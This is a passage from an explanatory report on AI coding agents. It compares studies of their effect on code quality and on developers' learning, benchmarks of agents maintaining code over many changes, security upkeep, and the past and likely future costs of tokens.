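In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) tracked GitHub projects over many months and used difference-in-differences to estimate what Cursor had changed. They compared 806 projects that added a Cursor settings file between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 that had similar activity beforehand but never added one.

In the first month, the projects' developers added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have and made 55% more commits. Commits were still up 14.5% in the second month, but the researchers found no clear gain in speed after that.

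The code's problems lasted longer:

| Outcome after adopting Cursor | Average change | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | Yes |
| Commits per month | +2.6% | No |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +30.3% | Yes |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | No |

The checker scans code for likely faults without running it. Its complexity score is an estimate of how hard the code is to follow. (The paper's discussion section gives the rise in complexity as 25%, which doesn't match its own results table.)

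He and colleagues then tested whether complicated code slows a project down. In their model, the number of lines added in the following month is proportional to complexity^−0.718, all else being equal. If complexity doubles, the project adds 0.61 times as many lines (2^−0.718), a fall of 39%. The paper reports a 64.5% fall, but that figure comes from 2^0.718 − 1, which is the increase in lines added when complexity halves.

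By the same formula, the 41.6% rise in complexity would reduce the lines added by about 22%, which is too little to explain why the whole gain disappeared. In the model, Cursor multiplies the lines added by an estimated 2.8, so complexity would have to reach more than four times its original level to cancel that out.

Some developers probably stopped using Cursor. He et al. suggest that people tried it enthusiastically, became frustrated when it failed on harder work, and gave up. Projects kept a gain in speed in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings. The researchers couldn't measure how much anyone used Cursor, because the settings file shows only that someone set it up.

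Half of the projects had three or fewer contributors, so they are more like a hobbyist's photo editor than like Microsoft's products. But the developers used tools from 2024 and 2025, and many of the comparison projects probably used some AI too.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The trial found no sign that AI-assisted code was harder to change, while the Cursor study found that AI made code more complex and that complex code slowed people down. Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things.

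The trial's quality score is an average across the program's files, weighted by size, while the Cursor study's complexity score is a total for the whole project. If a photo editor grows from ten files to twenty of similar size and clarity, the average stays about the same and the total roughly doubles. Someone changing one tool might not notice the difference, but someone replacing the way the editor stores colours would have twice as many files to check.

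Growth in the code seems to account for most of the extra complexity. When He and colleagues controlled for code size in their month-by-month model, adopting Cursor increased complexity by only about 9%. By their formula, that would reduce the lines added by about 6%. A slowdown of that size would be well within the trial's interval, which runs from about 52% less time to 22% more.

The studies are therefore compatible. AI-assisted code may be only slightly harder to work with per line, but a project that produces far more of it becomes expensive to maintain. People who add features because each one costs only a few dollars to build still have to keep every one working.

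Neither study covers a program that agents wrote almost entirely and nobody read. Most people in the trial worked closely with their AI tools, and the second group of developers read the code they inherited, so RasterLab and Photon Studio may be harder to hand over than the code in the trial.

### What developers learn when AI writes the code

Maintenance is also slower if the owner never understood the program. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial for Anthropic that tested how much developers learn while working with AI. The participants were 52 mostly junior developers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once.

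The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two small features with Trio. Half of them had a chat assistant that could see their code and would write the full solution if asked. All of them then took a quiz without AI that tested whether they could find bugs, read code and explain the main ideas.

According to Anthropic, developers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who didn't. The AI group finished the task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults, the skill a maintainer needs most. Developers without AI made more errors during the task, and the researchers think fixing those errors helped them learn.

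How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Way of working with the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
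| Asked it a question or two, then handed over all the code writing | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix faults | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are very small, and Shen and Tamkin formed them afterwards by watching screen recordings. The developers who asked good questions may simply have been more capable or curious. The quiz also came immediately after the task, so it didn't measure what the developers would remember a year later.

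The assistant was a chat tool running on GPT-4o, an older model. Developers normally hand an agent the whole job, so the loss of understanding with agents is probably at least as large. An experienced developer who already knows how Undo commands work loses less, because she can judge the agent's design without writing the code herself.

Understanding the code can help an owner direct the agent, though this matters less if the owner never has to look at it. In the earlier undo example, the agent's tests passed while the program filled the computer's memory. A person who knew that the program stored full copies of the picture could have told the agent what to change. Without that knowledge, the owner can only report that the program is slow and hope the agent finds the cause.

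### Security flaws

Fixing security flaws is a part of upkeep that owners can easily miss, because an insecure program may work perfectly until someone attacks it. For example, a photo editor has to open files from strangers, and a picture designed to exploit a fault in the file-reading code could let an attacker run commands on the user's computer. Opening fifty normal pictures as a test won't reveal that fault.

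In the Cursor study, warnings rose by 30.3%, but this doesn't show whether the projects became less secure. The warnings cover other faults and poor style as well as security problems, and some may be false alarms.

He and colleagues also summarise earlier research, which found security flaws in code from the first versions of Copilot and from ChatGPT. Controlled experiments gave conflicting results on whether developers write more or less secure code with AI's help. These studies tested tools that suggested lines of code or answered questions. An agent that writes an entire file reader may make different mistakes, and the person directing it is less likely to read the code.

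The choice of programming language removes some of the risk. ArtCraft's programs are written in Rust, which normally prevents the memory errors behind many attacks that use malicious files. But Rust doesn't stop a program from saving a password where anyone can read it, or from trusting an update that came from the wrong server. After Sumner's agents translated Bun into Rust, the project still went through 11 rounds of automated security review. A hobbyist can ask an agent for a similar review, but needs to repeat it as the program and its libraries change.

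### Can agents do the upkeep?

Supporters of AI coding can reply that much of this concerns human maintainers. If an agent can read 50,000 lines in minutes, it matters much less that code is duplicated or that the owner has forgotten how it works, because the owner only has to describe a fault for the agent to fix it.

Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) gave agents the code of Proof, a document program whose live-collaboration feature kept crashing. Patches were no longer enough, so the agents had to redesign and rewrite that part of the program. Claude Fable 5 scored 91, compared with 89 and 96 for two senior engineers who did the same job. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63 and Opus 4.7 scored 33.5. The benchmark covers only one program, but it suggests that the best agents can repair a badly designed system as well as experienced engineers can.

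Routine tasks are also cheap. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave each model three attempts at each of 21 tasks using Rails, a toolkit for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of its 63 attempts. All 63 cost $75 in total, or about $1.20 each.

But maintenance is a series of changes, each made to the code left by the previous one. Two 2026 benchmarks tested agents on such series, and they did considerably worse.

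*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 26 programming jobs of 5 to 15 rounds each. Later rounds added requirements, corrected earlier ones or contradicted them. After each round, automatic tests checked everything the program was still supposed to do, and a run ended at the first failure.

Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76.7% of rounds when it started each one from a correct reference version of the program. When it had to build on its own earlier work, it earned 54.0% of the available credit, even with four attempts at each job. It reached the end of 42.3% of the jobs. Weaker agents tended to miss requirements early, while stronger ones got further and then missed changes to the requirements or broke something that had worked.

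Part of this gap comes from the benchmark's scoring. An agent with a 76.7% chance of passing each round would pass nine rounds in a row only about 9% of the time, even if its code never got worse. Low scores on long jobs therefore don't prove that the code got worse. Still, a steady 23% failure rate per change would be a serious problem for an owner, because someone would have to notice and correct each failure.

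*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured the code's condition directly. Agents built 36 programs and extended them over 196 stages in total, starting each stage in a fresh session with no memory except the code. One job is to write a tool that searches Python files, and later stages add other languages, more flexible searches and automatic fixes. If the agent builds the details of Python into every part of the tool, it has a lot to undo at the second stage.

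To measure tangled structure, Orlanski and colleagues gave each function a weight:

weight = number of paths through the function × √(lines of code)

They then calculated the share of each program's weight in functions with more than ten paths. For example, a program might have one 100-line function with 25 paths and ten 25-line functions with 5 paths each. The large function weighs 25 × √100 = 250, and the small ones together weigh 10 × 5 × √25 = 250, so the share is 50%. The agents' programs averaged 68%, compared with 34% for 473 open-source Python projects.

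The share rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the open-source projects' histories. Opus 4.7 expanded one program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly by adding nearly identical branches for each new option.

The cost of a stage also rose 2.2 times from the first to the last, but even later stages usually cost only a few dollars, so the failures matter more than the higher token bill. GPT-5.5, the best model in the study, passed every test in only 14.8% of stages, and no agent completed any of the 36 programs without a failure.

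That standard is very strict because the agents never saw the tests, and an error at the second stage could fail every stage after it. GPT-5.5 got the main features right at 66.8% of stages. A builder who keeps a good set of tests and lets the agent run them should get better results than these.

Newer models have improved, but they still fail at least one test at most stages. On the benchmark's leaderboard, which Snorkel AI publishes, GPT-6 Astra passes every test at 16.3% of stages. Opus 5.5 does so at 14.3% of stages and costs about $1 a stage, compared with 8.2% and $2.17 for Opus 4.7.

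### What regular clean-ups can save

Asking for tidy code from the beginning has a limited effect. When Orlanski and colleagues told some agents to avoid common kinds of clutter, the share of GPT-5.5's code weight in complicated functions fell from 49% to 21%. But in most cases the code still got worse from stage to stage, and GPT-5.5 passed every test at 9.2% of stages, compared with 14.8% without the instructions.

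Developers can also stop adding features from time to time and have an agent repair the code's structure. The agent merges duplicated functions, splits overgrown ones, and runs all the tests to check that the program still behaves as before. Carlini had one of his agents merge duplicates while the others worked on the compiler. He and colleagues suggest that teams schedule clean-ups whenever measures of code quality get bad enough.

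Whether cleaning up the code is worthwhile depends on how often the program changes. Suppose the owner of a photo editor spends an hour directing and checking the first new feature after a clean-up. Each later feature takes six minutes longer than the one before, because there are more places for something to break.

- Without clean-ups, 20 features take 39 hours.
- With a one-hour clean-up after every five features, they take 27 hours if each clean-up removes all of the accumulated trouble.
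- If each clean-up removes only half of it, they take about 32 hours.

The tokens for three clean-ups might cost $10 or $100, less than the value of the saved time at $50 an hour. But if a photographer builds a small tool with five features in six hours and then leaves it alone, a clean-up would take a seventh hour and save nothing unless she later wanted to change the tool.

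## Will tokens stay this cheap?

The price of a given level of coding ability will probably keep falling, but heavy users may still pay more. The tokens that cost $510 on Anthropic's best public model in mid-2025 would cost $90 on Opus 5.5, a far better model. Meanwhile, the most capable models have become a separate, more expensive tier, and agents run for longer. Investors are probably subsidizing the heaviest subscribers, but Anthropic's accounts give little evidence that they also subsidize API prices.

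### Price per token, tokens per task and cost per finished task

The price per token is only one part of the cost of a task:

cost per finished task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Suppose a model costs $1 per million tokens on average, uses 10 million tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time. A finished task then costs $20 on average. Another model costs twice as much per token but uses 6 million tokens per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, so a finished task costs $15. These figures assume that a retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt and that checking is free. If a person has to find the failures, the more reliable model has a bigger advantage.

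### List prices since 2025

The Claude prices below come from Anthropic's price list and, for the latest model, its *Claude Fable 5.2*. The GPT-6 prices come from OpenAI. The GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 prices come from two independent listings, *OpenAI API Pricing* and VePrompts' *OpenAI*, and their cached prices assume the 90% discount that OpenAI gives on its later models.

The last column shows what the tokens used to build the $170 Google Docs clone would cost at each model's prices, assuming 230.2 million read from the cache, 2.8 million newly processed and 1.5 million written. The column compares prices only, because different models would have needed different numbers of tokens.

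| Date | Model | Input, per million | Cached input | Output | Clone's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | $15 | $1.50 | $75 | $510 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | $1.25 | $0.125 | $10 | $47 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (same prices through Opus 5) | $5 | $0.50 | $25 | $170 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | $0.175 | $14 | $66 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $1 | $50 | $340 |
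| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $0.25 | $50 | $168 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1 | $50 | $333 |
| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | $67 |
| By early October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $90 |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $134 |

Anthropic's Opus models became 82% cheaper for this mix of tokens in about 17 months. OpenAI's top price rose, and the same tokens cost seven times as much on GPT-6 Astra as on GPT-5. But GPT-6 Sol, the next model down, costs only slightly more than GPT-5.2 did. Yotta Labs (2026), a company that sells computing power, reports that OpenAI priced GPT-6 Sol at half the rate of the model it replaced.

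Whether prices rose or fell therefore depends on whether a builder insists on the newest top model.

### Same price, bigger bill

Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, had the same list prices as Opus 4.6 but cost more to use because, by Anthropic's estimate, it divides the same text into up to 35% more tokens. According to The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6*, the developer Abhishek Ray found an average increase in tokens of 32.5% on real Claude Code content and 47% on technical documentation. A community comparison of 483 requests found that token use and cost both rose 37.4%.

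With 32.5% more tokens, the clone would have cost about $225 instead of $170. The agent would also have filled its million-token memory after about 420 steps instead of 560.

The change also reduces the later savings. Opus 5.5's list price for ordinary input and output is 20% below Opus 4.6's, but if it still divides text as 4.7 did, the same code costs about 6% more to process as new input (0.8 × 1.325 = 1.06). An agent would then save money with Opus 5.5 only because cached input is cheaper. Processing the clone's text would cost about $119, 30% less than with Opus 4.6, whereas the table's $90 suggests a saving of 47%.

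These counts measure the same text, but a better model may not need to read as much of it. The earlier 200-step session, which cost about $24 on Opus 4.6, would cost the same on Opus 4.7 if the agent finished in 170 steps, though the token counts don't show whether it would. Anthropic also warned that Opus 4.7 thinks more at higher effort settings, and customers pay for that thinking as output.

The effort setting, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers, can affect cost more than the list price does. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports results from FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's code change is good enough to merge into a real open-source project. Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 a task at the High setting and $44.70 at Max, nearly seven times as much, although the price per token was the same. Max also scored lower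 than the setting just below it, so a builder who leaves an agent on the highest setting could pay more for no benefit.

### Cheaper tokens and cheaper results

Fable 5.1 had the same headline prices as Fable 5, but its cached input cost 75% less, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). That change cuts the bill for the clone's tokens from $340 to $168. Every price then fell by a fifth with Fable 5.2.

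A model with higher token prices can finish a job for less money. Opus 5.5 costs half as much as Fable 5.2 per token of new input and output, and the same for cached input. But on FrontierCode, Opus at its Max setting averaged $12.82 a task, while Fable at High got nearly the same score for $6.72. Opus must have used between 1.9 and 3.8 times as many tokens, depending on how much of its input came from the cache. If a score of 45.5% means that 45.5% of tasks succeed, a mergeable change costs roughly $28 with Opus at Max and $15 with Fable at High.

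Franzen suggests Fable for jobs where retries are already adding to the cost, such as a bug that survives several rounds of diagnosis. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding, where a cheap first attempt usually works.

Mid-priced models have also overtaken recent top ones. *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on FrontierCode, ahead of Fable 5.1 (32.4%) and GPT-6 Astra (42.8%), which both cost 2.5 times as much for new input and output. A few months earlier, Opus 5 came out at half the price of Fable 5 and did better on many tasks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Anthropic ran or chose most of these comparisons, and trying a model on one's own project is a better test than a benchmark. Still, builders who wait a few months have usually been able to buy the same ability for less.

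### Do AI companies sell tokens at a loss?

The argument that token prices will rise usually starts with subscriptions. A user on a $200 monthly plan can use tokens that would cost $1,428 at API prices, as Xihe did, or over $30,000, as the heaviest reported user did. If API prices are close to the cost of producing the tokens, the company loses a lot of money on these users. According to this argument, investors cover the loss to win customers, and prices will rise to the real cost when investors stop.

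The weak step is treating the API price as the cost. The AI company sets that price, and it may include a large profit.

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, which allows a rough check. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this spending covers both training new models and serving customers, and that revenue per dollar of computing had risen to $2.08 from about 40 cents in early 2025.

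The $5.6 billion includes training, so the computing cost of serving customers must be less than 48% of revenue. Sacra, a research firm, cautions that the 48% ratio doesn't establish a gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. Calculating the margin would require the split between training and serving, and other costs such as customer support.

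Earlier figures fit this. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion in 2025 on serving customers who paid it $4.5 billion, based on press reports of a 40% gross margin. The company lost money that year because it spent another $4.1 billion on training.

So Anthropic's customers, taken together, were already paying more than the cost of serving them. Covering the company's other expenses is harder. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, an 8% margin, but Sacra reports an operating loss of $1.26 billion for the first nine months of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, but adjusted figures leave out some expenses, such as paying staff in shares.

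Subscriptions could still be losing money. About 74% of Anthropic's revenue over the past year came from 11,900 large customers, and the rest came from some 40 million smaller ones. If the smaller customers provided a quarter of the second quarter's revenue ($2.9 billion) but accounted for two-thirds of its computing costs ($3.7 billion), Anthropic would be losing money on them while still making a profit overall.

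The 48% also gives a ceiling on the cost of serving individual subscribers. Xihe's $1,428 of tokens would have cost Anthropic at most about $690, if they were typical of the tokens it sells. To break even on a $200 fee, Anthropic would have to serve those tokens for 14% of the API price. That is possible, especially for text read from the cache at night on otherwise idle machines. Anthropic almost certainly lost money on the user with more than $30,000 of tokens.

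Most subscribers use far less than that. Suppose nine out of ten people on a $200 plan each use tokens worth $300 at API prices, the tenth uses $5,000 worth, and serving costs a quarter of the API price. Together they pay $2,000, and serving them costs $1,925. If one of the nine also starts using $5,000 worth, serving the group costs $3,100. A company in that position gains more by limiting the two heavy users than by raising the price for all ten.

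AI companies have already changed what their flat-fee plans include. In June 2025 Cursor replaced the fixed number of requests in its $20 plan with $20 of usage at API prices. It later apologised for its handling of the change and offered refunds for unexpected charges. In August Anthropic added weekly limits to its subscriptions, which it expected to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. It said one user on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of its models. More changes like these are likely, and they can suddenly make a large build more expensive for a hobbyist on a flat plan, even if the monthly fee stays the same.

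Subsidies may be more common at the cheapest end of the market. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the cheapest tokens sell for less than they cost to serve and that private lenders fund the gap. Anthropic's accounts can't show whether this is true, because Anthropic doesn't charge those prices.

### What heavy users spend

Some teams spend far more than the typical $150 to $250 per developer per month. *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* describes a small startup whose founders had automated much of their work by April 2026. Agents fixed merge conflicts, updated libraries and dealt with minor faults unprompted, and one founder was submitting 30 pull requests in a day. After many emails about extra charges, the other founder added up the bills and found they were spending $10,000 a week.

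That is about $43,000 a month, nearly the cost of three developers at $15,000 each. The founder decided this was too much, since the same money would hire a pretty good engineer. Within a couple of days, they had cut the spending sharply while keeping most of the speed.

Much of the money had been wasted. Agents had been reading the full output of every test run when they needed only the word "success". Agents running on Cursor's servers pushed unfinished work to GitHub about ten times as often as sessions directed by a person, and each push set off another round of tests and AI checks. Agents on a company's own laptops are harder to forget about, because somebody has to leave the laptop open.

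Some companies spend this much on purpose. The founder's account cites StrongDM, a software company that said in February that firms should be spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day. Over 21 working days that is $21,000, which would raise the monthly cost of a $15,000 engineer to $36,000. The engineer would have to produce 2.4 times as much value to justify it. The Microsoft engineers who adopted agents merged 24% more pull requests, though they presumably spent far less on tokens.

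Advice from AI companies' staff can be misleading about cost. OpenAI has described letting agents try ideas freely and throwing away the failures at almost no cost, but its engineers don't pay for their tokens.

By June, larger companies were complaining too. According to the same account, Uber objected to the cost of agents, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, was trying to do more with agents for less, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called token costs a "huge issue". Microsoft's decision to move most of its engineers off Claude Code may have had less to do with cost, since the replacement came from its own subsidiary.

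### What could push prices down or up

Competition is the strongest reason to expect lower prices. Within about two months, OpenAI halved the price of its middle model and Anthropic cut the prices of both Opus and Fable. Franzen notes that Fable 5.2 now costs 20% less than GPT-6 Astra at standard rates. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, partly because people disliked several Opus releases, and a company that is losing customers can't easily raise prices.

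Open-weight models limit how much the leading companies can charge. Anyone with suitable computers can download and run such a model, so competition among the companies that host it keeps the price fairly close to the cost of running it. GLM 5.2, one of the stronger open-weight models for coding, cost around $1 per million input tokens in June 2026, when Fable 5 cost $10.

A cheap model can save much less on a real job than its list price suggests. Cursor's Composer, another cheap model, cost $0.50 per million input tokens in June, a twentieth of Fable's price. But it charged $0.20 per million for cached input, and Fable 5.2 now charges the same, so Composer has lost its price advantage on the tokens that make up most of the bill in long sessions. The startup's founder also warns that a cheap model given too hard a job may keep writing wrong code for a long time, and someone then has to review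 it.

Better chips and software lower the cost of producing tokens. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing rose about fivefold in little more than a year, while its Opus prices fell by two-thirds. Spending a smaller share on training may explain some of the rise, but the rest would be hard to achieve without producing many more tokens per dollar. Tully reports that Anthropic has also begun buying some of its chips instead of renting them, which takes more money up front but could reduce its costs later.

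The main pressure to raise prices comes from the money that AI companies have promised to spend. Tully counts $630 billion in Anthropic's computing contracts, and the company can't cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion. The part it can't cancel equals more than six years of revenue at the third quarter's pace of $16.8 billion. Models also go out of date quickly. Azhar (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of the company's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, so it has to earn back the cost of training each one soon after release.

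These commitments may not lead to higher prices, however. If demand falls short, Anthropic will have to pay for the computers anyway, and selling time on them cheaply is better than leaving them idle. Prices are more likely to rise if demand outruns the supply of chips, or if several rivals fail and the survivors have less competition. Open-weight models would still be available in that case, but they trail the best models.

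### What a tripling would do to a $2,000 build

Suppose a desktop photo editor cost $2,000 in tokens, the sum reported for the first version of Photon Studio. Its owner spent 40 hours directing the work and values their time at $50 an hour. Upkeep takes five hours a month for five years, as in the earlier example, plus $25 a month in tokens.

| Over five years | Today's prices | Prices triple | Cost per task halves | Both |
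|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to build | $2,000 | $6,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Time to direct the build | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Tokens for upkeep | $1,500 | $4,500 | $750 | $2,250 |
| Time for upkeep | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Total | $20,500 | $27,500 | $18,750 | $22,250 |

Tripling the price of tokens raises the total by about a third, and halving the cost per task lowers it by about 9%. The owner's time affects the total much more. Cutting upkeep from five hours a month to three would save $6,000, nearly enough to offset the tripled token price.

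The result is different for someone who doesn't count their time. A hobbyist who enjoys the work would pay $3,500 over five years at today's prices but $10,500 if prices tripled, and might then decide not to start. The startup spending $10,000 a week would have to pay $30,000 a week for the same work or cut its agents' work by two-thirds.

Subscribers' costs could more than triple. If the person who built the editor got the $2,000 of tokens from one month of a $200 plan, ending flat-rate plans would raise the build cost tenfold, even at current API prices.

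Even if prices tripled from their December 2026 level, Opus 5.5 would cost $12 per million tokens of input, $60 for output and $0.60 for cached input, all less than Anthropic charged for Opus 4 in May 2025. A builder could also switch to a cheaper model such as GPT-6 Sol, where the same tokens cost about a quarter less than on Opus 5.5. But a weaker model may need more attempts, and each failed attempt uses some of the owner's time as well as tokens.
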